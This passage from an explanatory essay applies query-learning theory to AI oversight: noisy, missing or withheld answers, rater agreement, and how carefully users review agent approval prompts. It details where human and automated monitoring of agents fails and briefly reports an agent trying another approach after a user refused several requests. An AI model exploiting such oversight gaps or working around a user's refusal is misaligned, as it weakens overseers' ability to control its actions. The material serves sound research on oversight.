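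Rankings have the same problem. Gu and Xu note that exact sorting is impossible when the learner can compare each pair only once. Only a direct comparison shows which of two neighbours in a ranking is better. A ranking of 100 options contains 50 separate pairs of neighbours, so with 20% errors the chance of getting them all right is at most 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. An approximate ranking is still possible, and Gu and Xu cite a method that, for error rates below 1/16, very probably places each of *n* options within order log *n* positions of where it belongs.

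A hidden exception is even harder to find. Suppose there are a million combinations and the user is persistently wrong about one in 1,000 of them. Then about 1,000 permitted combinations look forbidden, and the agent can't tell them from the real exception.

### Correct counterexamples and wrong answers

Counterexamples can correct persistent errors. Angluin and colleagues study an overseer who gives wrong answers on up to ℓ cases that an adversary selects, but always responds correctly to a proposed rule.

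The example of the user who forbids an agent to have both customer records and network access illustrates their method. The user again returns a counterexample with four permissions: records, network, deletion and installation. The agent asks whether the user would still forbid this set without records. The right answer is no, but the user says yes. The agent drops records, finds that it can't drop anything else, and adds the combination of network, deletion and installation to its list of forbidden combinations.

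This combination is actually permitted, so the user can return it as a counterexample to the next proposal. The agent then deletes it from the list. It also records that the user permits this combination and therefore every subset of it, and from then on it relies on that record instead of the user's answers about those combinations.

For 30 permissions and 16 forbidden combinations, the original algorithm needs at most 17 proposals and 480 questions. The proof by Angluin and colleagues implies that five wrong answers raise these limits to 172 proposals and 77,190 questions. If the user said "I don't know" in those five cases instead, 17 proposals and 630 questions would be enough, provided the agent's verdicts on the five cases didn't matter. Angluin and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could bring the limits for wrong answers closer to those for "I don't know" answers.

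They also give a general method for classes, such as finite automata, in which adding a few exceptions to a rule leaves it reasonably short. The learner runs an ordinary algorithm, such as L*, as if all the answers were right. When a counterexample contradicts an earlier answer, the learner records the correction and starts again, so five wrong answers can cause at most five restarts.

All these results depend on correct responses to proposals. Counterexamples may be reliable, since someone has usually looked into a failure before reporting it. The final acceptance is less reliable, because a person who gives wrong answers about single cases could easily overlook a mistake in a whole rule.

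### Systematic errors

Related questions help only if the overseer makes different mistakes on different cases. A biased overseer may make the same mistake on all of them.

Suppose an agent keeps asking a user for permission to upload crash logs, and the user approves every upload. The agent gets the same answers whether the user has no objection or would object if they knew that the logs contain customers' names.

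More generally, suppose two worlds have different targets, but the overseer's probability of giving each reply is the same in both, whatever the question and the earlier answers. The learner chooses its first question in the same way in both worlds, and each later question depends only on what has happened so far, so the answers have the same distribution in both. The learner therefore ends with any given rule equally often in both worlds. Because the targets differ, if it finds the right rule in the first world with probability *a*, it finds the right rule in the second with probability at most 1 − *a*. One of these probabilities is at most 50%, so in at least one world the learner is wrong at least half the time, however many questions it asks.

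The proof covers comparisons and counterexamples as well as yes-or-no questions. The learner can avoid this result only if it has information that rules out one of the worlds.

The learner might know that the candidate rules are very different from one another. Suppose the overseer may be wrong about any ℓ cases. If two rules disagree on 2ℓ cases or fewer, the overseer could answer half of those cases according to one rule and half according to the other, and the learner couldn't tell which rule is true. If every two rules disagree on more than 2ℓ cases, the learner can ask about all the cases and choose the rule that conflicts with the fewest answers. This is the true rule, because it conflicts with at most ℓ answers and every other rule conflicts with more than ℓ. The table applies this to rules on 20 attributes, or 2²⁰ prices for the spending limit.

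| Class of rules | Fewest cases on which two rules disagree | Wrong cases the learner can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 524,288 | 262,143 |
| At most three required safeguards | 131,072 | 65,535 |
| Any number of required safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one exception | 2 | 0 |
| Spending limit | 1 | 0 |

A learner that assumes the user requires at most three safeguards can therefore recover from tens of thousands of wrong answers, even if an adversary chose them. Without that limit on the number of safeguards, it may be unable to recover from even one wrong answer.

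Knowing where the overseer is unreliable would also help. If an agent knew that its user didn't know what crash logs contain, it could explain this before asking, or ask someone else. But knowing where the errors are doesn't by itself reveal the right answers.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, argues that a learner needs only a limited number of comparisons if something flags the cases in which the overseer is biased. The argument fails for the two worlds Gaikwad defines. Suppose that in the first world action A is better, and the overseer prefers the better action 60% of the time. In the second world B is better, and the overseer prefers the better action 40% of the time. The overseer prefers A 60% of the time in both worlds, so no number of comparisons can separate them, with or without the flag.

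The learner also has to know the direction of the bias. If it knew that the overseer preferred the worse action 60% of the time in the flagged cases, it could choose the action the overseer rejected more often. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 comparisons would then be enough for 95% confidence.

### How often are human overseers wrong?

Many questions of judgement have no answer key, so researchers measure how often people agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used the scores to infer which of two proposals each researcher preferred, then compared these preferences with those of others who hadn't taken part in that discussion.

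We can convert agreement into an error rate if we assume that every question has a right answer and that two people each get it wrong independently with probability *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². The last column of the table shows 20 bits divided by the information per answer at that error rate.

| Judgements | Agreement | Implied error rate | Answers needed for 20 bits |
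|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 38% | About 460 |
| After discussion, with strong confidence | 68% | 20% | 72 |
| Pairs selected for the final benchmark | 77% | 13% | 46 |

The first figure is so close to 50% that the initial judgements may have contained almost no shared information. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all levels of confidence was 49% afterwards. The improvement came from combining discussion with strong confidence, which occurred in only 65 of 353 comparisons. If this share is typical, collecting 72 such answers would take nearly 400 judgements, hardly fewer than the 460 in the first row. The final benchmark also includes only pairs that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, so they were probably easier to judge than most.

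The conversion assumes random, independent errors, but many of the disagreements seem to have had other causes, judging by the recorded discussions. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which a second reading could fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. In 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. In these last three groups, which make up 53% of the disagreements, a researcher would probably give the same answer if asked again.

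Asking more researchers could average out their different expectations if their errors were independent. It wouldn't settle a disagreement about how much novelty matters, because the researchers may have different targets without either being wrong. A developer would then have to decide whose answers count.

Errors that everyone shares also don't show up as disagreement. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers from two organisations and acknowledge that the group's views may not be representative. If all ten overrated the same technique, they would agree, and the error rate estimated from their agreement would be too low.

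The approval prompts in Claude Code could hide a systematic error in the same way. A user who approves by reflex says yes both to actions they want and to actions they would reject if they read the prompt, so the agent can't learn the difference by asking again.

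## What if the overseer cannot or will not answer every question?

The failed experiment on handwritten digits is a well-known case of a learner asking for judgements that people couldn't make reliably. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes how Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried in 1992 to get a program to learn to tell two digits apart, such as a 5 and a 7. The program started with one image of each and could blend them in any proportion. Baum and Lang originally planned to use a binary search along the blends to find the point where the 5 turned into a 7.

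Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes if the screen flashed one blend after another, so they let people scan the blends with a mouse and click on one that was only just recognisable. The program that used these clicks did worse than three standard methods that learned from extra labelled images. It also did worse than a simple rule that ignored the clicks and put the boundary halfway between the two starting images. It did better only than a randomly tilted boundary through the same midpoint.

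Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* had earlier reported a proof that queries let a learner train neural networks with up to four hidden units in polynomial time, but the proof assumed that the queries would be answered.

### Why good questions are hard to answer

A question is informative if either answer would rule out some of the remaining candidates, and in a binary search such questions get closer to the boundary as the search goes on. The first may be far from it, but the second is at most a quarter of the range away and the third at most an eighth. If people can't judge cases within 5% of the range on either side of the boundary, they can't answer any question from the fifth onwards. Angluin and colleagues note that psychologists find it normal for people to be inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

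Sometimes the learner can stop after the fourth question. It hardly matters how a program classifies a blur that nobody would write, and a spending limit that is wrong by a few cents does little harm. Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995) show in *Learning with unreliable boundary queries* that some rules, such as one that sets limits on two weighted totals, remain learnable even if the answers near the boundary may be wrong. They assume that typical cases don't come from that region. That assumption is less safe for an agent whose borderline cases include destructive commands.

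Another remedy is to keep the questions close to real cases. In a model that Awasthi and colleagues proposed in 2012, the learner may ask only about cases that differ from a real example in a few attributes. A coding agent could take a command from its log and ask whether the user would still permit it without a backup. Bary proves that questions that change only one attribute can be enough to learn DNF rules, under an assumption about the examples. Without questions, learning those rules is computationally hard if decision trees are hard to learn.

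Bary also thinks researchers generalized too much from the digit task. Finding the edge between two digits is strange, and the program didn't use any ordinary examples alongside the clicks.

### Questions that get no answer

An overseer who doesn't know the answer can say so instead of guessing. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* studies an overseer who has a fixed probability of not knowing the answer for each case. Asking about the same case again gets the same "I don't know", but the overseer's counterexamples are still correct.

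If half the answers are missing, a learner can find *m* forbidden combinations of *n* permissions with on the order of *mn*² queries on average, compared with *mn* when the overseer always answers. For 16 combinations and 30 permissions, that is 14,400 queries instead of 480, ignoring constants. When the learner gets no answer about removing one permission, it asks about removing several at once. If that doesn't work, it adds all the slightly smaller sets to its list as guesses and uses later counterexamples to remove the wrong ones.

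Simon's *How Many Missing Answers can be Tolerated by Query Learners?* gives a method that works with more than 60% of answers missing and is as efficient as the original algorithm. *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher That Almost Does Not Answer* gives a method that tolerates even more missing answers. If a fraction *p* of the answers is missing, it takes on the order of (*mn*/(1 − *p*))² queries. With 99% missing, that is about 2.3 billion queries in the same example, which is polynomial but far more than a person could handle.

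A learner can still learn forbidden combinations when some answers are missing, because it can often recover a missing answer from other questions. But Simon also constructs a class for which membership queries become useless even when only a tiny share of answers is missing.

Unanswered questions slow learning more when they fall in the worst places. Suppose an agent is learning which of 20 safeguards a user requires, and the user can't answer about the 21 commands that have all the safeguards or lack just one. If the user requires 18 safeguards, only one of the 190 commands that lack two is permitted, and the agent has to find it. Angluin and colleagues prove that this may take 189 answers, although 20 would be enough if the user could answer everything. Their method needs at most 441 questions in this case, including the unanswered ones.

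### People who need time to decide

Sometimes people can't answer because they haven't yet decided what they think. In *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, Huang, Li and colleagues give the example of someone sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball. The person answers easily until a page about basketball jerseys comes up. After seeing several such pages, the person may suddenly decide how to treat all of them. Researchers had observed this in earlier experiments with people building text classifiers.

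In the model, the person initially abstains on every case in an unclear region. Each new question about the region has a probability β of prompting a decision, which then covers the whole region for good. The learner never updates on an abstention. Suppose there is one unclear region and the target is among the candidates. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs at most

(3/β) ln(4/δ)

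queries on top of what it takes to learn the rule twice, once for the part the person already understands and once for everything. With β at 10% and δ at 5%, the extra term is about 131, although the average wait is only ten questions about the region. With *K* unclear regions, the extra cost grows roughly as *K* ln(*K*/δ)/β.

The wait matters only if the learner needs answers about the unclear region. Huang and colleagues simulated a search for a threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the unclear region ran from 0.4 to 0.6, the number of extra queries grew almost in proportion to 1/β. β made almost no difference when the region ran from 0.7 to 0.9, because the learner soon stopped asking about it.

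In a second simulation, the learner had to recognise the digit 5 among handwritten digits. When the simulated person was unsure about 3s, which resemble 5s, and rarely reached a decision, choosing which questions to ask saved nothing compared with asking at random. When the person was unsure about 1s instead, choosing questions always helped.

Huang and colleagues suggest helping people decide by showing them a screenful of similar cases, without asking for labels. An agent could do the same before asking a user about an unfamiliar kind of action.

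### Answers withheld on purpose

Other overseers know the answer but benefit from withholding it. *The Human-AI Substitution Game* (Yan and Zhang, 2024) considers workers whose answers train the system that will replace them. If the company pays for each answer, the workers earn more when learning takes longer. Data-labelling companies have the same incentive.

Yan and Zhang model a labeller who may refuse any question but never lies. The learner pays for answers but not for refusals, and pays nothing if the labeller leaves it no way to identify the target. They prove that for some classes, refusals raise the number of paid answers from order log *n* to order *n*, where *n* is the number of cases.

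Suppose a pool contains 2²⁰ ordinary cases, exactly one of which is forbidden, and 20 index cases whose verdicts give the forbidden case's number in binary. With a willing labeller, the learner needs only the 20 index answers to identify the forbidden case, but if a strategic labeller refuses to give them, the learner may need 1,048,575 answers about the ordinary cases.

But a refusal also gives the learner information. In the search for a spending limit, suppose the labeller refuses to say whether a price of $50.01 is acceptable, which is the only question that separates limits of $50.00 and $50.01. Since the labeller must leave the target identifiable, the learner can rule out both limits.

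Yan and Zhang's algorithm uses this information to count only the candidates that are still identifiable, and asks the question that splits them most evenly. The number of paid answers is at most ln |C| times the lowest number that any method could guarantee, plus one. For the spending limit, a more detailed form of their bound gives at most 28 paid answers, compared with 20 from a willing user. The algorithm also detects when the labeller has made every candidate unidentifiable, and stops.

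These counts leave out the refused questions, and there could be many of them. That is reasonable for measuring what the learner is charged, but an honest overseer also spends time reading a question before declining to answer it.

### One question about many cases

A learner can ask fewer questions if each one covers more cases. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) lets the learner pick a region and ask whether every case in its pool that falls in that region has a particular verdict. The overseer answers yes or no and doesn't have to supply a counterexample.

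In the earlier example, a million actions lie on a chart of cost against risk, and the user's boundary is a straight line. The learner can always draw two lines that divide the actions into four regions with at least a quarter of them in each. The user's boundary can't cross all four regions, so at least one region contains only permitted or only forbidden actions. For each region, the learner asks whether the user permits everything in it and whether the user forbids everything in it. These eight questions settle at least a quarter of the actions. Repeating this on the remaining actions settles all million with fewer than 400 questions, while the method that used comparisons could take 2,400.

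The questions in this example are easy to describe because two lines define each region. Some other classes require more complicated regions. Kontonis and colleagues measure this complexity by the regions' VC dimension. If the candidate rules have VC dimension *d*, the learner can settle *n* cases with on the order of *d* log *n* questions, using regions of VC dimension at most 6*d*. But for some classes, if the regions have VC dimension (*d* − 2)/3 or less, the number of questions must grow as a power of *n*. The table shows their results for particular kinds of rules, leaving out constants and, in the last row, some logarithmic factors.

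| Kind of rule | VC dimension of the regions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Any class of VC dimension *d* | At most 6*d* | *d* log *n* |
| Up to *d* permitted ranges of one quantity | 2 | *d* log *n* |
| One permitted range for each of *d* quantities | log *d* | *d* log *n* |
| Limit on a weighted total of *d* quantities | *d*³ | *d*³ log *n* |

The VC dimension measures how much information the learner must give to describe a region, which may have little to do with how hard the question is for a person to answer. The first question in the example covers about 250,000 actions. A user who can reason about the rule may answer at once, but one who can only judge single actions would have to check them all. Similarly, 20 questions about regions could find a single hidden exception among a million combinations, but only if the user remembers the exception when asked about half a million combinations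 at once.

People already give answers of this kind when they write standing rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without software backgrounds set rules about everyday consequences, such as spending money or deleting things. A rule can also require the agent to ask when a case comes up, and the overseer then has to answer a single question again.

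### Agreement on many objectives

Any method of asking has to convey enough information. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how much is needed for several people and AI systems to agree on several objectives. There are *N* agents in total and *M* objectives, each of which scores the possible states of a task from 0 to 1. The agents exchange messages until every pair expects the same score on every objective, to within ε, with probability more than 1 − δ.

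Nayebi proves that in the worst case this takes at least on the order of

*MN*² log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. For one person, one AI system, ten objectives and ε = 0.01, that is about 270 bits, ignoring constants. With 100 agents, it is about 660,000. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the cost, while doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

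A stronger bound applies if each bit can change the agents' beliefs only gradually and they first settle on shared starting beliefs in a particular way. The agents then need on the order of *MN*²(*D*ν + log(1/ε)) bits, where *D* is the number of states and ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are. If 20 yes-or-no attributes describe a state, *D* is about a million. With ν = 0.1, two agents would need about 420,000 bits for a single objective.

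Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives. The argument is convincing if there are many unrelated objectives. But Nayebi proves this intractability only for some objectives and starting beliefs. If the same ten weights determined a thousand objectives, answers about one would help with the others.

The bounds are also too loose to predict how many answers people would have to give. Nayebi's protocol guarantees agreement after on the order of *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. With two agents, one objective, and ε and δ both at 0.1, the second term alone is 1.28 million, while the general lower bound is about 13 bits.

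Real agents have limited computing power and can only estimate what others believe by sampling. In Nayebi's analysis, the upper limit on the time they need then grows exponentially with the number of states. If two agents must behave almost like perfect reasoners, the limit far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, even when they start with the same beliefs and tolerate errors of 1/2. This limit is for one protocol, and a better one might be much faster.

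Nayebi proves a lower bound for protocols of the same type, in which agents prepare by sampling from each other's beliefs. If the agents' beliefs differ only about a very rare state, they must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before sending the first message. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the states where failures would be most dangerous, instead of covering all states evenly.

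### How carefully do people answer?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, up from an earlier 93% reported by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A more informative test used dangerous commands. Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a software vendor that reported Anthropic's results in August 2026. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Long sessions may involve different people or tasks, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

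If reviewers' lapses were independent, it would take 21 reviewers, or 59 at the 5% rate, to have a 95% chance that at least one blocked a given dangerous command. In practice their lapses are probably related, since some commands are hard for anyone to interpret.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and file systems, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some users do because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can authorise any code in the file, so even an attentive user can't tell from the prompt what the command will do.

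A prompt could show what an action would change and whether the user could undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. It also reports that after one user refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary they had meant to set. In query learning terms, the user had answered questions about single actions and couldn't see which rule the agent had inferred.

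*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reviews research showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to be moving from answering membership queries to giving counterexamples. This takes fewer answers, but the user has to notice a mistake in time to stop it.

### Can AI judges answer instead?

In the same test, Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline during a session. If people then reviewed the 116 commands it missed and caught 13.6% of them, they would stop only about 16 more. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is large. Someone still has to specify whether a particular user wants to send passport details to a travel service, because a classifier that recognises dangerous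 commands doesn't have that information.

AI judges can also replace some of the human labels in an evaluation, but fewer than their accuracy suggests. Suppose an overseer wants to know how often a system's answers are wrong. A person labels a random sample, and an AI judge labels the same sample and a much larger pool. The overseer uses the sample to estimate how the judge's labels differ from the person's, then corrects the judge's estimate for the pool. By a standard result in statistics, the best such correction reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the person's labels and the judge's.

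Suppose 20% of the system's answers are wrong, and the judge flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The judge is then correct 88% of the time, but ρ² is only about 0.43. An overseer who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs about 570. To reduce the number of human labels tenfold, a judge that was equally accurate on right and wrong answers would have to be correct slightly more than 98% of the time. The overseer could use the judge's labels without correction, but would then conclude that 24% of the answers were wrong.

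People and AI judges can also divide the work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that when checking factual claims in AI outputs, combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. If people get the cases on which the AI is least confident, they have fewer questions to answer, but those questions are probably harder.

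AI assistance also made the human raters more accurate, but they relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence.
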